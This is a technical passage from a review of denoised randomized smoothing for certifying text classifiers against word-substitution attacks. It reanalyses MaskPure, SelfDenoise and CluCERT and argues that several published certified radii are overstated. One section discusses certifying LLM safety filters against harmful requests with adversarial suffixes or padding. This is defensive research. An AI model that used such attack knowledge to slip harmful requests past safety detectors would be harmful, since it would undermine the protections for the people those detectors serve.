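They used a smaller version of BEiT than Carlini and colleagues and only 100 test images, so each image accounts for one percentage point. Their CIFAR-10 results come from 500 images. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy rose from 23.0% to 42.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 46.6% with adjusted noise, so most of the gain came from simply fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. At a radius of 0.25, adjusting the noise made no difference, and a method with no denoiser did better (74.9% against 69.6%).

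The main advantage of a separate denoiser is that the classifier can stay fixed, and fine-tuning the classifier on denoised input gives this up. An engineer who can retrain the classifier could also train it directly on noisy input, so the denoiser is worth keeping only if adding it gives better certified robustness than that direct training.

### Trained mask-fillers for text

Gietz and Kalita's MaskPure applies the same idea to masked text. One BERT model fills in the masked words, and a second, fine-tuned only on intact news articles, classifies the result. Gietz and Kalita fine-tuned the first model to predict hidden words in the AG News training texts so that its output would resemble news. An earlier purification method used one model for both jobs, and they suspect that the two training goals interfered with each other.

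The table compares MaskPure with RanMASK on AG News. The last column gives the largest radius any base classifier can have on a 40-word text.

| Mask rate | RanMASK accuracy | MaskPure accuracy | MaskPure, published median radius | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 93.1% | 2 | 1 |

Every published radius exceeds the limit by one word. Gietz and Kalita followed Zeng and colleagues' procedure, so they probably repeated the error of returning the first radius that fails. They also report a radius of 1 at a mask rate of 10%, where no certificate is possible. They take this as a sign of efficiency because RanMASK's table starts at 40%, but the corrected median is zero for both methods at those rates.

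With one word subtracted, both methods have a median radius of 1 at mask rates of 60% and 70%. Even that may be too high, because Gietz and Kalita also use the vote share in place of β. At a 70% mask rate, their test passes with a vote share of 0.72, while the valid test requires more than 0.80.

At a mask rate of 70%, a classifier that had never trained on masked text was only 1.4 points less accurate than RanMASK, even though RanMASK used the stronger RoBERTa. A trained filler can therefore provide much of the benefit of noise-augmented fine-tuning, at least on news. Gietz and Kalita report no results above 70%, so their comparison doesn't cover the rates at which RanMASK certifies three or four words.

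The paper's main results are for attacks at a mask rate of 30%, where no certificate exists. Under TextFooler, accuracy on AG News was 84.0% when the system returned only the winning label and 53.5% when it averaged the classifier's scores. As with RanMASK, much of the apparent robustness comes from withholding scores that the attack could use.

### Purified requests and their limits

Chen and colleagues' safety filter uses a diffusion language model in place of BERT. The next table gives the average certified radius, in tokens, for four detectors at a 10% noise rate.

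| Detector | Masked tokens | Randomly replaced tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The two kinds of noise give similar radii except with Llama-3-8B. All the figures depend on the filter's threshold of 0.0046%. Raising it to 10% reduces the average radius to zero, because a changed token stays visible in 90% of the copies and the detector would then have to flag every copy to certify even one change.

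The threshold also limits how much a better denoiser could help. With masking, the filter can certify d changes only if ρ^d, the share of copies that hide all of them, is above the threshold. That allows at most four changes at a mask rate of 10% and seven at 25%. Chen and colleagues repeated each request to lengthen it, which gives the denoiser and detector more chances to find the harmful words.

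| Times the request appears | Radius at 10% masking | Radius at 25% masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 |
| Limit | 4 | 7 |

With five repetitions, the system is already so close to the limit that a perfect denoiser would add almost nothing. Single requests leave more room for improvement in principle, but the noise often removes the few words that make such a request harmful.

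They also certified the detector against a narrower attack, which can change only what follows the first ten tokens of a request, including a block of added padding. The denoiser can read those ten tokens unmasked without breaking the guarantee, because the attacker can't change them. The average radius was 6.57 tokens with 25% of the remaining tokens masked, and unlimited with all of them masked, because the detector then used only the first ten tokens.

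*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also uses padding to turn an added suffix into a substitution, but it combines a random choice of tokens with Gaussian noise on their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The certificate then accounts for how far each token's embedding moves as well as how many tokens change. A denoiser could be added here too, as long as it received only the selected, noisy embeddings.

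### Fluent words and wrong labels

Text denoisers usually learn to restore hidden words, but restoring more of them does not ensure that the classifier gives the right label. Suppose one denoiser restores 15 of 20 hidden words in a sports report, but all 15 are common words such as "the" and "of", and it puts a company's name where the report had a team's. Another restores only five words but fills the other gaps with sporting terms. The classifier is more likely to label the second denoiser's text "sports", even though the first denoiser is better at reconstruction.

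The classifier also can't distinguish the words the denoiser fills in from the original ones. At a mask rate of 90%, a 40-word text has four original words and 36 filled-in words after denoising. If "touchdown" is one of the original words but the denoiser has filled the gaps with fluent text about a company, the filled-in words may outweigh the real evidence. If the gaps were left as [MASK], a classifier trained on masked text would be able to base its prediction on the four original words.

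The way a denoiser chooses words can decide the vote. Suppose a 20-word film review has a single opinion word and the mask rate is 70%, so the word is visible in 30% of the copies. In the other copies, the denoiser assigns a probability of 60% to a positive word and 40% to a negative one, and the classifier's label matches whichever word appears.

- If the denoiser always inserts the likeliest word, a positive review has a vote share of 1.0 and a negative one only 0.30. The smoothed classifier certifies the first and mislabels the second.
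- If the denoiser draws words at random according to their probabilities, the vote shares are 0.72 and 0.58. The smoothed classifier labels both reviews correctly but certifies neither, because a one-word guarantee needs more than 0.80.

Salman and colleagues' stability loss suggests that a text denoiser would be better trained to fill the gaps so that the classifier gives the same answer as on the intact text. Neither MaskPure nor Chen and colleagues' diffusion model was trained this way. One difficulty is that a denoiser chooses whole words, and the classifier's error cannot pass back through words as directly as through pixels.

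Other methods avoid generated words. *CluCERT* (2025) substitutes synonyms, and *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) reports that at high mask rates, deleting the masks works much better than guessing the masked words.

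## Asking a language model to fill in the masked words

A large chat model can both classify and complete sentences, so it can act as its own denoiser. Zhang and colleagues call this method SelfDenoise, and it requires no training or access to the model's weights. They report that it certifies more texts than masking alone. This gain came from deleting the [MASK] symbols rather than filling them in, since SelfDenoise deleted them at every mask rate they chose that was high enough to certify a word.

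### One text, step by step

For a film review, SelfDenoise works as follows:

1. It masks a random share of the words, as RanMASK does.
2. It sends the masked copy to the language model with an instruction to replace each [MASK] with a suitable word. The result should read naturally and have the same length as the masked sentence.
3. It sends the completed sentence back to the same model and asks whether the sentiment is positive or negative.
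4. It repeats these steps for many masked copies and returns the most frequent label.

At mask rates of 70% or more, the second step is instead to delete the [MASK] symbols and pass on only the remaining words, a method known as mask removal.

The prompt for filling in masked film reviews includes two solved examples. In one, the masked sentence is "[MASK] reassembled from [MASK] cutting-room [MASK] of any [MASK] daytime [MASK]", and the answer is "apparently reassembled from the cutting-room floor of any given daytime soap". Five of the 11 words are missing, but the visible ones make "floor" and "soap" fairly easy to guess. In the other, five of 16 words are masked, so neither example has most of its words missing.

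The fill-in prompt for news articles has no solved examples and requires exactly one word per gap. For classification, it is the news prompt that has examples (four sample articles, one for each topic) and the film prompt that has none.

The guarantee holds even if the model does not follow these instructions and returns a longer sentence or changes a visible word, because its answer depends only on the masked copy. Such mistakes matter only if they lower the vote share.

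Filling in the masked words is much harder at the mask rates that certification requires. At 80%, the sentence about the daytime soap keeps two of its 11 words, perhaps "reassembled" and "daytime". A model could then write "happily reassembled for one last wonderful season of great daytime television", which follows every instruction but turns a negative review into a positive one. Removing the masks instead would leave "reassembled daytime", which reveals little about the sentiment but adds no false evidence.

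### How the experiments worked

Zhang and colleagues used Alpaca, a version of the language model LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. In the baseline, which they call RanMASK, the same model classified the masked copies directly. They did not fine-tune Alpaca for either method.

They certified 100 test texts from each dataset, using 500 masked copies to estimate each vote share. They expressed the radius as a budget, the percentage of a text's words that an attacker may change, and reported certified accuracy for budgets from 1% to 10%. For each budget and method, they tried nine mask rates between 10% and 90% on separate validation texts and used the best one on the test texts.

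Choosing the mask rate on validation texts doesn't affect the guarantee, because the rate is fixed before any test text arrives. Choosing a rate separately for each test text would be unsafe, since an attacker's changes could then change the rate. But because the rate varies with the budget, the results describe several smoothed classifiers, and an operator would have to pick one and accept its results at every budget.

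Certification is somewhat harder with 500 copies than with the 5,000 Zeng and colleagues used. If the confidence bound allows a 5% chance of error, showing that a vote share exceeds 0.70 takes about 74% of the votes in a sample of 500 and about 71% in a sample of 5,000. The smaller sample affects both methods equally.

### The size of the gain

Zhang and colleagues report that SelfDenoise improves on RanMASK's certified accuracy by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News at a 5% budget. These must be relative gains, because certified accuracy on 100 test texts is always a whole number of percentage points and cannot rise by 11.5 points. The researchers also report relative gains for accuracy under attack, describing an increase from 57.0% to 64.5% as a 13.2% improvement.

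Only a few pairs of whole numbers fit the reported gains without exceeding the model's accuracy on intact text. On SST-2, the number of certified reviews out of 100 must have risen from 26 to 29, 52 to 58, 61 to 68 or 78 to 87. On AG News, the number of certified articles out of 100 must have risen from 19 to 24, 38 to 48 or 57 to 72. SelfDenoise therefore certified 3 to 9 more reviews and 5 to 15 more articles.

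Each figure comes from a single run, and a difference of a few texts could be due to chance. SelfDenoise was ahead at all ten budgets on both datasets, which makes a real advantage more likely. However, the results at different budgets use the same texts, so they are not independent.

### Which step produced it

The table shows the mask rates that Zhang and colleagues chose and whether SelfDenoise filled or removed the masks. It also gives each budget in whole words, rounded down, for a 20-word SST-2 sentence and a 40-word AG News article.

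| Budget | SST-2, words | SST-2, RanMASK | SST-2, SelfDenoise | AG News, words | AG News, RanMASK | AG News, SelfDenoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 10% | 20%, filled | 0 | 20% | 50%, filled |
| 2% | 0 | 10% | 20%, filled | 0 | 20% | 50%, filled |
| 3% | 0 | 10% | 30%, filled | 1 | 70% | 70%, removed |
| 4% | 0 | 10% | 30%, filled | 1 | 70% | 80%, removed |
| 5% | 1 | 80% | 70%, removed | 2 | 80% | 80%, removed |
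| 6% | 1 | 80% | 80%, removed | 2 | 80% | 80%, removed |
| 7% | 1 | 80% | 80%, removed | 2 | 90% | 90%, removed |
| 8% | 1 | 80% | 90%, removed | 3 | 90% | 90%, removed |
| 9% | 1 | 80% | 90%, removed | 3 | 90% | 90%, removed |
| 10% | 2 | 80% | 90%, removed | 4 | 90% | 90%, removed |

SelfDenoise removed the masks at every budget that amounts to at least one word. It filled them in only at mask rates of 20% to 50%, where no base classifier can certify even one word by majority vote, so filling in words did not contribute to any valid certificate in these results.

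The comparison is clearest on AG News. At a 5% budget, both methods mask 80% of the words, so the overlap probability Δ is the same. The only difference is whether Alpaca's input contains the [MASK] symbols, so the 26.3% gain comes entirely from deleting them. The two methods also use the same mask rate at six of the other seven AG News budgets from 3% up.

On SST-2 at a 5% budget, RanMASK and SelfDenoise differ in mask rate as well as in mask removal. In a 20-word sentence, RanMASK leaves four words visible and needs a vote share above 0.70 to certify against a change to one word, while SelfDenoise leaves six visible and needs a share above 0.80. The lower mask rate did better in validation despite its stricter requirement, presumably because removing the masks helped Alpaca more with six words visible than with four.

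### Budgets smaller than one word

Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracy even at mask rates where certification is impossible. One likely reason is that their definition lets an attacker change at most a stated percentage of the words, which can be less than one word in a short sentence. For example, 4% of a 20-word sentence is 0.8 words, so the attacker cannot change any word and a correct answer is enough to count as certified.

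They also refer readers to Zeng and colleagues' algorithm, which returns a radius one word too large. If their code follows it, a correctly labelled 20-word sentence with no guarantee gets a radius of one word, or 5%.

In both cases, the results at the smallest budgets measure ordinary accuracy. The chosen mask rates support this explanation. For RanMASK, the best rate jumps from 10% to 80% on SST-2 at a budget of 5%, and from 20% to 70% on AG News at a budget of 3%. At these budgets, a text of typical length first has to withstand a one-word change. Rounding fractions of a word up would have required a one-word guarantee even at a 1% budget, and no mask rate of 50% or less could have been best.

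The problem also occurs at larger budgets when sentences are short. About 58% of SST-2 test sentences have 20 words or fewer, and 5% of a 15-word sentence is less than one word. The 11.5% gain on SST-2 therefore probably combines one-word guarantees for longer sentences with ordinary accuracy on shorter ones. AG News is much less affected, because only 2.6% of its test articles have 20 words or fewer.

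The radii above one word may also be too large. Zhang and colleagues mention setting the correction factor β to either 1 or the vote share, and the algorithm they refer to uses the vote share. For a 40-word article with 80% of its words masked, a valid two-word guarantee needs a vote share above 0.864. The same article would pass with a vote share of 0.625 if the test used the vote share in place of β and included the extra word in the radius. If both methods used the same test, the comparison is still informative, but their certified accuracy may be overstated.

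In the low-budget results, filling seems to help Alpaca cope with more missing words. On AG News, accuracy was highest at a mask rate of 50% when Alpaca filled the gaps and 20% when it read the masks directly. On SST-2, the best rate was 20% to 30% with filling and 10% without. These experiments don't show whether the benefit continues at rates high enough for certification.

### Why removing the masks helps

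One of the sample articles in the news prompt reports that short-sellers on Wall Street are making money again. It has 21 words, so a copy with 80% of them masked keeps four, perhaps "Bears", "short-sellers", "Street's" and "again". If the masks are left in, these four words are scattered among 17 copies of the string [MASK]. Removing the masks leaves Alpaca with just the four words, which clearly suggest business. If the visible words were "claw", "into", "band" and "green", no way of handling the masks could help much.

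Alpaca was not pretrained to treat [MASK] as a gap, and neither of the classification instructions that Zhang and colleagues publish explains the symbol. Adding a sentence to the baseline's prompt, such as "[MASK] marks a missing word; judge the text from the words that remain," might therefore have produced some of the gain.

Removing masks adds no information, so it can help only when the masks themselves hurt a model's accuracy. In the *CERT-ED* experiments on AG News, fine-tuned RoBERTa did slightly better with masks than with deleted words. This suggests that most of the benefit of removing masks on AG News may disappear once a model has learned to handle them.

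SelfDenoise's certificate covers only substituted words, even when it removes the masks. An engineer who plans to remove the masks could instead use deletion as the noise and get the wider guarantee of *CERT-ED*, which also covers inserted and removed words. Huang and colleagues explain that this is possible because deletion can reduce texts of different lengths to the same shorter text.

### Filling has not had a fair test

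*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, the 2024 version of the work, gives no figures for filling and removal at the same mask rate, so readers cannot tell how large the difference is or at what mask rate one method overtakes the other.

SelfDenoise both fills the gaps and can certify a word at only one tested mask rate, 60%, and validation never selected that rate. This is weak evidence against filling, because certifying one word requires a vote share above 0.90 at a 60% mask rate but only above 0.80 at 70%. RanMASK, which does no filling, never used 60% either.

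A direct test would use the same masked copies at rates of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and classify each copy in three ways:

- with the masks in place and a prompt that explains them
- with the masks removed
- with the masks filled in

At each rate, Δ would be the same for all three, so any difference in certified accuracy would come from the treatment of the masks. Testing removal at rates below 60% as well would show whether filling gives higher accuracy at those rates.

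Gietz and Kalita's experiments with MaskPure come closest to testing this approach at useful mask rates. MaskPure matched the median radius of fine-tuned RanMASK at mask rates of 60% and 70%. However, its model was trained to fill in masks in news articles, whereas SelfDenoise only prompts Alpaca, so the result may not apply to SelfDenoise.

### Accuracy under attack

Zhang and colleagues also tested each method against two attack programs, each of which could change up to 10% of the words in a text. DeepWordBug introduces misspellings, and TextBugger combines misspellings with word substitutions. The table shows accuracy on 200 texts from each dataset.

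| Dataset and method | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| SST-2, SAFER | 85.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| SST-2, RanMASK | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
| SST-2, SelfDenoise | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| AG News, Alpaca alone | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| AG News, SAFER | 83.0% | 55.5% | 53.0% |
| AG News, RanMASK | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| AG News, SelfDenoise | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

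SelfDenoise was the most accurate method under both attacks, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. In this test it did fill in the masks, but every method used a noise rate of 5%, which is too low to certify anything. At that rate, a 40-word article has only two masked words, and any word the attacker changes remains visible in 95% of the copies.

Filling two gaps is therefore unlikely to explain an improvement of 12 or 13 points over RanMASK on AG News. More plausibly, Alpaca also corrects misspelled words while rewriting the text. The instruction to make the sentence natural and coherent encourages this, but Zhang and colleagues do not measure it.

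A later study of damaged instructions supports this explanation. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) altered the model's instruction but not the texts to be classified. They then asked the model to repair the instruction before using it, giving it some solved examples but masking nothing. They tested Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks. The table shows the average share of accuracy lost because of the damaged instruction, so a fall from 90% to 81% counts as a loss of 10%.

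| Treatment of the instruction | Misspellings (DeepWordBug) | Replaced words (TextFooler) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| The model repairs it once | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| The model repairs it up to five times | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| A fine-tuned model repairs it up to five times | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Another model masks and refills important words | 11.0% | 18.2% |

One round of repair removed about four-fifths of the loss from misspellings but only a quarter of the loss from replaced words. A misspelling is easy to recognise and correct, while a wrong word may still fit the sentence. Fine-tuning the model on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts made it much better at repairing replaced words but somewhat worse at repairing misspellings.

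The method in the last row is closer to filling in masks. It masks the words that most affect how predictable the instruction is, uses a masked language model to generate replacements, and keeps the most predictable versions. The results were worse than when the damaged text was left unchanged, so making a text more fluent does not necessarily make it more useful to the classifier. Agrawal and colleagues did not certify any predictions, so their results concern only resistance to particular attacks.

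SelfDenoise's 2024 experiments also included 50 harmful requests. With 30% of the words masked, the chat model Vicuna failed to understand 8% to 14% of the attacks under RanMASK, but none when it filled in the masked words first. Filling in the words can therefore keep an instruction intelligible at moderate mask rates.

### A later comparison with GPT-3.5

*CluCERT* compares SelfDenoise with RanMASK on GPT-3.5, using 1,000 noisy copies of each text. The average certified radius rises from 1.24 words with RanMASK to 1.38 with SelfDenoise on SST-2, and from 2.78 to 3.08 on AG News, a relative gain of about 11% on each dataset. The experiments used 2,000 examples from each dataset, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

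The paper describes SelfDenoise as filling in masked words. If the rerun did this at high mask rates, it would provide evidence for reconstruction that the original experiments lack. With a valid majority-vote certificate, an average radius of 3.08 would require masking more than 80% of the words in at least some articles, because no 40-word article can have a radius above 3 at an 80% mask rate.

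However, *CluCERT* multiplies Δ by a factor between 0 and 1, much as Zeng and colleagues do with β, so the radii may be too large. It also removes the less important words from every text before applying either method, so the radii apply to shortened texts. The figures therefore suggest that SelfDenoise does better than masking with a classifier that hasn't been prepared for it, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from filling in words and how much from removing the masks.

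The same paper also attacked both methods with Vicuna in place of Alpaca. On AG News, DeepWordBug succeeded against 42.6% of texts with RanMASK and 30.9% with SelfDenoise. On SST-2, the rates were 47.4% and 35.7%, respectively. The improvement under attack is therefore not specific to Alpaca.

Alpaca, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are much weaker than current chat models. A stronger model should fill in masked words better, and Chen and colleagues' results with GPT-4o show how much the choice of model for this step can matter. But a stronger model may also classify masked text accurately without help, which would leave less for a denoiser to improve.

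### No comparison with fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues compare SelfDenoise with a RanMASK baseline that lacks the fine-tuning used in Zeng and colleagues' method of the same name. SelfDenoise's advantage over this baseline therefore does not show that denoising is better than fine-tuning.

The published figures suggest that filling in the masked words was not better than fine-tuning on AG News. Fine-tuned RoBERTa labelled 91.1% of articles correctly with only a tenth of their words visible, while Alpaca labelled 85.0% correctly with every word visible. Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of 11.4% of an article's words at a 90% mask rate, or about 9% after correcting for the extra word. SelfDenoise certified between 24 and 72 of 100 articles at a budget of only 5%. The test samples and numbers of copies differ, and the fine-tuned radii still include the approximation for β, so the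 comparison is rough.

Zhang and colleagues ran Alpaca on their own hardware, so they could in principle have fine-tuned it on masked text, although many users cannot fine-tune a large language model. Adding mask removal or filling to the fine-tuned model would show whether a denoiser still helps a classifier already trained on masked text.

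## Filling masks with synonyms and filtering the samples

SelfDenoise lets a language model choose the missing words, and the model may pick one that reverses the meaning of the text. To avoid this, *CluCERT* (Wang et al., AAAI 2026) fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word and discards samples that differ too much from the rest. Wang et al. report larger average radii than for RanMASK or SelfDenoise, but their proof does not support these radii.

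### The procedure

1. A language model grades the importance of every word in the text. The procedure keeps a fixed number of the most important words, in their original order, and drops the others.
2. It masks a random share of the words that remain.
3. It replaces each masked word with a similar one. The candidates come mainly from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, along with words that have similar embeddings and specialist word lists.
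4. It computes an embedding of each filled text, groups texts with similar embeddings into clusters, and keeps only the largest cluster.
5. The base classifier labels the texts in that cluster, and the most frequent label wins.

In the published example, the first step shortens a 15-word sentence about an airline to "The response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern passengers". One filled sample has "travel" in place of "flights" and "care" in place of "concern". In the experiments, Wang and colleagues also compared each filled text with the original input and removed any that were not similar enough.

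The certificate requires p − q > 2γΔ for every rival label, where q is the rival's vote share. The factor γ has the same purpose as RanMASK's β.

### Gains of a fraction of a word

Wang and colleagues tested CluCERT in the same GPT-3.5 experiments as RanMASK and SelfDenoise. They used SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, a set of math word problems whose labels are the numerical answers. The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words.

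| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT beats SelfDenoise by 0.20 words on SST-2, 0.43 on AG News and 0.24 on GSM8K. A gain of 0.20 words could mean that one review in five gained a word and the others gained nothing. Clustering adds only 0.07 to 0.13 words, so more than half of each gain comes from using synonyms without clustering.

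Wang and colleagues also call CluCERT's radii more stable, because their standard deviation is smaller relative to the average. But CluCERT's standard deviation in words is larger than RanMASK's, at about 1.6 compared with 1.4 on SST-2 and 2.8 compared with 2.4 on AG News.

An average radius can be misleading even when every certificate is valid. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, study image classification and prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, and that the average is extremely sensitive to improvements on easy examples.

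The number of words in a text limits its radius, but a classifier that ignores its input can still have a high average radius. At a mask rate of 90%, a classifier that labels every film review positive gets a valid radius of five words on every positive 20-word review. If half of the reviews are positive and the negative ones count as zero, its average radius is 2.5 words, well above CluCERT's 1.58. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting how the base model's accuracy on noisy copies varies across the test set, which for text means the distribution of vote shares.

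CluCERT also did better than SelfDenoise against attack programs, in tests that do not depend on the proof. With Vicuna as the classifier, TextBugger succeeded on 29.8% of AG News texts against CluCERT and 34.4% against SelfDenoise. On SST-2, the rates were 41.3% for CluCERT and 44.6% for SelfDenoise. Without the shortening step, CluCERT's rate on SST-2 was 45.5%, slightly worse than SelfDenoise's.

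### Certified answers to arithmetic problems

The GSM8K radii are a reason to doubt the certificates. For the problem "Tom has 3 apples and buys 2 more. How many does he have?", a guarantee against any one-word change would require the smoothed classifier to keep answering 5 after someone changed "2" to "7". It would also require 5 to be the most common answer among the copies that hide the "2", although nothing in those copies distinguishes 2 from 7.

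An average radius above one word is hard to explain if the masks hide the numbers, even though a model may sometimes guess a missing number and some problems contain numbers that do not matter. RanMASK's average of 0.80 is also surprisingly high. RanMASK does not fill in its masks, so synonyms cannot be the only source of the problem.

### A synonym depends on the hidden word

CluCERT's proof, like RanMASK's, relies on the original and altered texts giving the same copy whenever the mask hides every changed word. This follows from CluCERT's definitions, in which the filler reads only the masked text. A model that predicts missing words from their context, one option Wang and colleagues list, would fit that definition and meet the condition with any denoiser.

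A WordNet lookup cannot fill a mask from the masked text alone, because finding a synonym requires knowing the hidden word. Wang and colleagues describe their filler as synonym substitution that avoids calls to a language model, and their illustration shows synonyms of the hidden words. The published article does not link to code that might show a different procedure.

Suppose an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "careless" in the sentence about the airline. If that word is masked, SelfDenoise would process the same text in both cases. But synonym lookup might insert "considerate" into the original and "negligent" into the altered version, so the attacker would have influenced a copy that should be safe according to the proof.

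This can make the certificate wrong. For example, if a 20-word review has one opinion word and the base classifier recognises that word and all its synonyms, the vote share is 1.0, and at a mask rate of 90% the formula certifies five changed words. But replacing the opinion word with its opposite changes the label of every copy, so a single change reduces the vote share to zero.

The error is more obvious at a mask rate of 99%, where the rounding rule keeps none of the 20 original words, so Δ is zero for any number of changes. The formula would then certify the review against an attacker who replaces every word, although each sample would still contain synonyms of the attacker's words.

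A guarantee against arbitrary changes would require filling the masks from the visible words alone, as SelfDenoise does. That would probably mean giving up the fast lookup that accounts for most of CluCERT's reported 6.8-fold speed-up.

### When synonym filling can be sound

Wang and colleagues focus mainly on substitutions that preserve meaning, although their theorem covers any replacement. A similar method can give a valid guarantee against an attacker limited to a fixed table of synonyms. SAFER does this by measuring how much a word's possible replacements overlap with those of its synonyms.

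Suppose "film" and "movie" each have 100 possible replacements and share 95 of them. Ye and colleagues prove that swapping one for the other can change any label's vote share by at most 0.05. For ten swaps with the same overlap, the limit is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40. If both words have exactly the same replacements, swapping them has no effect on the vote share.

To make the overlaps large, they link words through chains of synonyms. If a linked group has at most 100 words, the whole group serves as the replacement set for each word in it. For larger groups, they use the 100 words closest in meaning to the word being replaced, so the overlap may be incomplete.

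The number of replacements affects both accuracy and the guarantee. On IMDB reviews, with a small convolutional network as the base classifier and an attacker free to change every word, the results were as follows:

| Maximum replacements per word | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT as the base classifier, certified accuracy reached 87.4%.

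CluCERT's filling step could use the same idea by dividing the vocabulary into fixed groups and filling each gap with a random word from the hidden word's group. If an attacker replaced a word with another from its group, the original and altered texts would produce the same distribution of samples whenever the mask hid that position. The formula for Δ would then be valid with γ set to 1.

Under this narrower threat, however, keeping some of the original words weakens the guarantee. If the procedure replaced every word with a random word from its group, as SAFER does for small groups, no swap within a group could affect the vote.

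### Choosing the important words before masking

The language model that ranks the words uses the full text, including any words the attacker changed, so changing one word can alter which other words the procedure keeps.

Suppose an attacker replaces "passengers" in the airline sentence with a word that ranks too low to keep, so "airline's" is kept instead. The shortened text now begins "The airline's response" instead of "The response delayed". Every word after the first has moved, so a single replacement in the original changes 10 of the 11 positions in the shortened text.

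Wang and colleagues state that they compute the radius on the shortened text. Taken literally, their guarantee covers an attacker who edits the shortened text after the ranking, but a real attacker edits the full text before submitting it.

One repair is to choose words by position, such as the first 30, so that changing one word of the original changes at most one word of the shortened text. Another repair is to mask the full text first and rank the visible words separately in each copy, which makes the ranking part of the base classifier. A third option is to drop words on a fixed list, such as "the" and "of", but replacing a listed word with an unlisted one then inserts a word into the shortened text. A deletion certificate such as CERT-ED's covers that case.

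Research on images offers a way to keep a separate ranking step. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves that a defence can adapt to its input if every step receives only a noisy version of the input and the certificate accounts for all the steps. Two steps with Gaussian noise levels σ₁ and σ₂ give the same certified radius as one step with noise level σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses this approach to guide a diffusion denoiser towards the input image, adding noise at each guiding step and accounting for that step in the guarantee.

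A version for text could rank words using one masked copy and classify a second, with new masks for every vote. If each mask independently hid 95% of the words, both masks would hide a given changed word about 90% of the time. The guarantee against one change would be about as strong as with a single mask that hid 90%, but the ranking model would receive only 5% of the words.

### Discarding samples after drawing them

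The confidence bound on the vote share assumes that the samples are independent and that every sample is counted. Clustering breaks this assumption because whether one sample is counted depends on the others. It also changes the quantity being estimated from the vote share over all samples to the vote share within whichever cluster is largest.

Suppose 1,000 samples form two clusters, one of 520 samples all labelled positive and one of 480 all labelled negative. The vote share for "positive" is 0.52, which is too low to certify anything. After the procedure discards the smaller cluster, all 520 remaining votes are positive, and the lower confidence bound is about 0.994. For a 20-word review at a mask rate of 90%, that bound certifies a radius of five words, even with γ set to 1.

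An attacker who changes one word affects about 100 of the 1,000 samples, even if the filler leaks nothing about hidden words. Moving only 21 samples to the negative cluster makes it the larger one. The procedure then discards every positive vote and returns "negative".

Wang and colleagues give a theorem that clustering always increases the radius. They assume that clustering raises the correct label's share by some amount ε and lowers every other label's share by at least as much. This assumption concerns only the original text, so it does not rule out an attack changing which cluster is largest.

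The conclusion does not follow even if the assumption holds. The radius is a whole number, so the proof rounds the gain down, and the result can be zero. For example, with a 40-word text, four visible words, γ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the proof's formula adds no certified word if the text barely qualified for its previous radius.

A valid filter would apply a rule fixed in advance to each masked and filled copy separately, without comparing the copy with the original text. Rejected copies would remain in the total as votes for no label. Such a filter could still help, because CluCERT's condition depends on the gap between the labels' vote shares. Suppose the correct label has 55% of the votes on a 40-word text and its only rival has 45%. At a mask rate of 90%, a one-word guarantee needs a gap of more than 20 percentage points. If the filter rejected 25 points of the rival's votes and none of the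 correct label's, the gap would grow from 10 points to 35, enough for the guarantee.

### The estimate of γ

The proof defines γ as the highest probability that two filled texts get different labels, taken over every pair of texts that differ in at most d words and every mask that shows a changed word. If the filler and classifier always give the same output for the same input, each of these probabilities is either 0 or 1, so a single pair with different labels makes γ equal to 1.

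However, Wang and colleagues replace γ with the vote share p to compute radii. They assume that whether a copy shows a changed word is roughly independent of whether the classifier labels that copy correctly. As with RanMASK's β, this is true on average over random positions but can fail for the positions an attacker would choose.

With more than two labels, the estimate is too low even for average positions. Suppose 55% of a news text's votes go to sports and 15% go to each of the other three topics. If an attack turns every copy that shows a changed word into a vote for business, sports loses 0.55Δ and business gains 0.85Δ. The gap between them shrinks by 1.40Δ, but the formula allows for only 2 × 0.55Δ = 1.10Δ.

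Setting γ to 1 fixes this step without extra computation, but it reduces the certified radius of some texts. Wang and colleagues report no radii with γ set to 1, so their results do not show how much of the advantage, a fraction of a word, would remain.

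## What the extra accuracy costs in computation

Training or denoising can make each vote more reliable, but a certified answer still takes hundreds or thousands of model calls. Its cost is

n × (denoising + classification) + T / Q,

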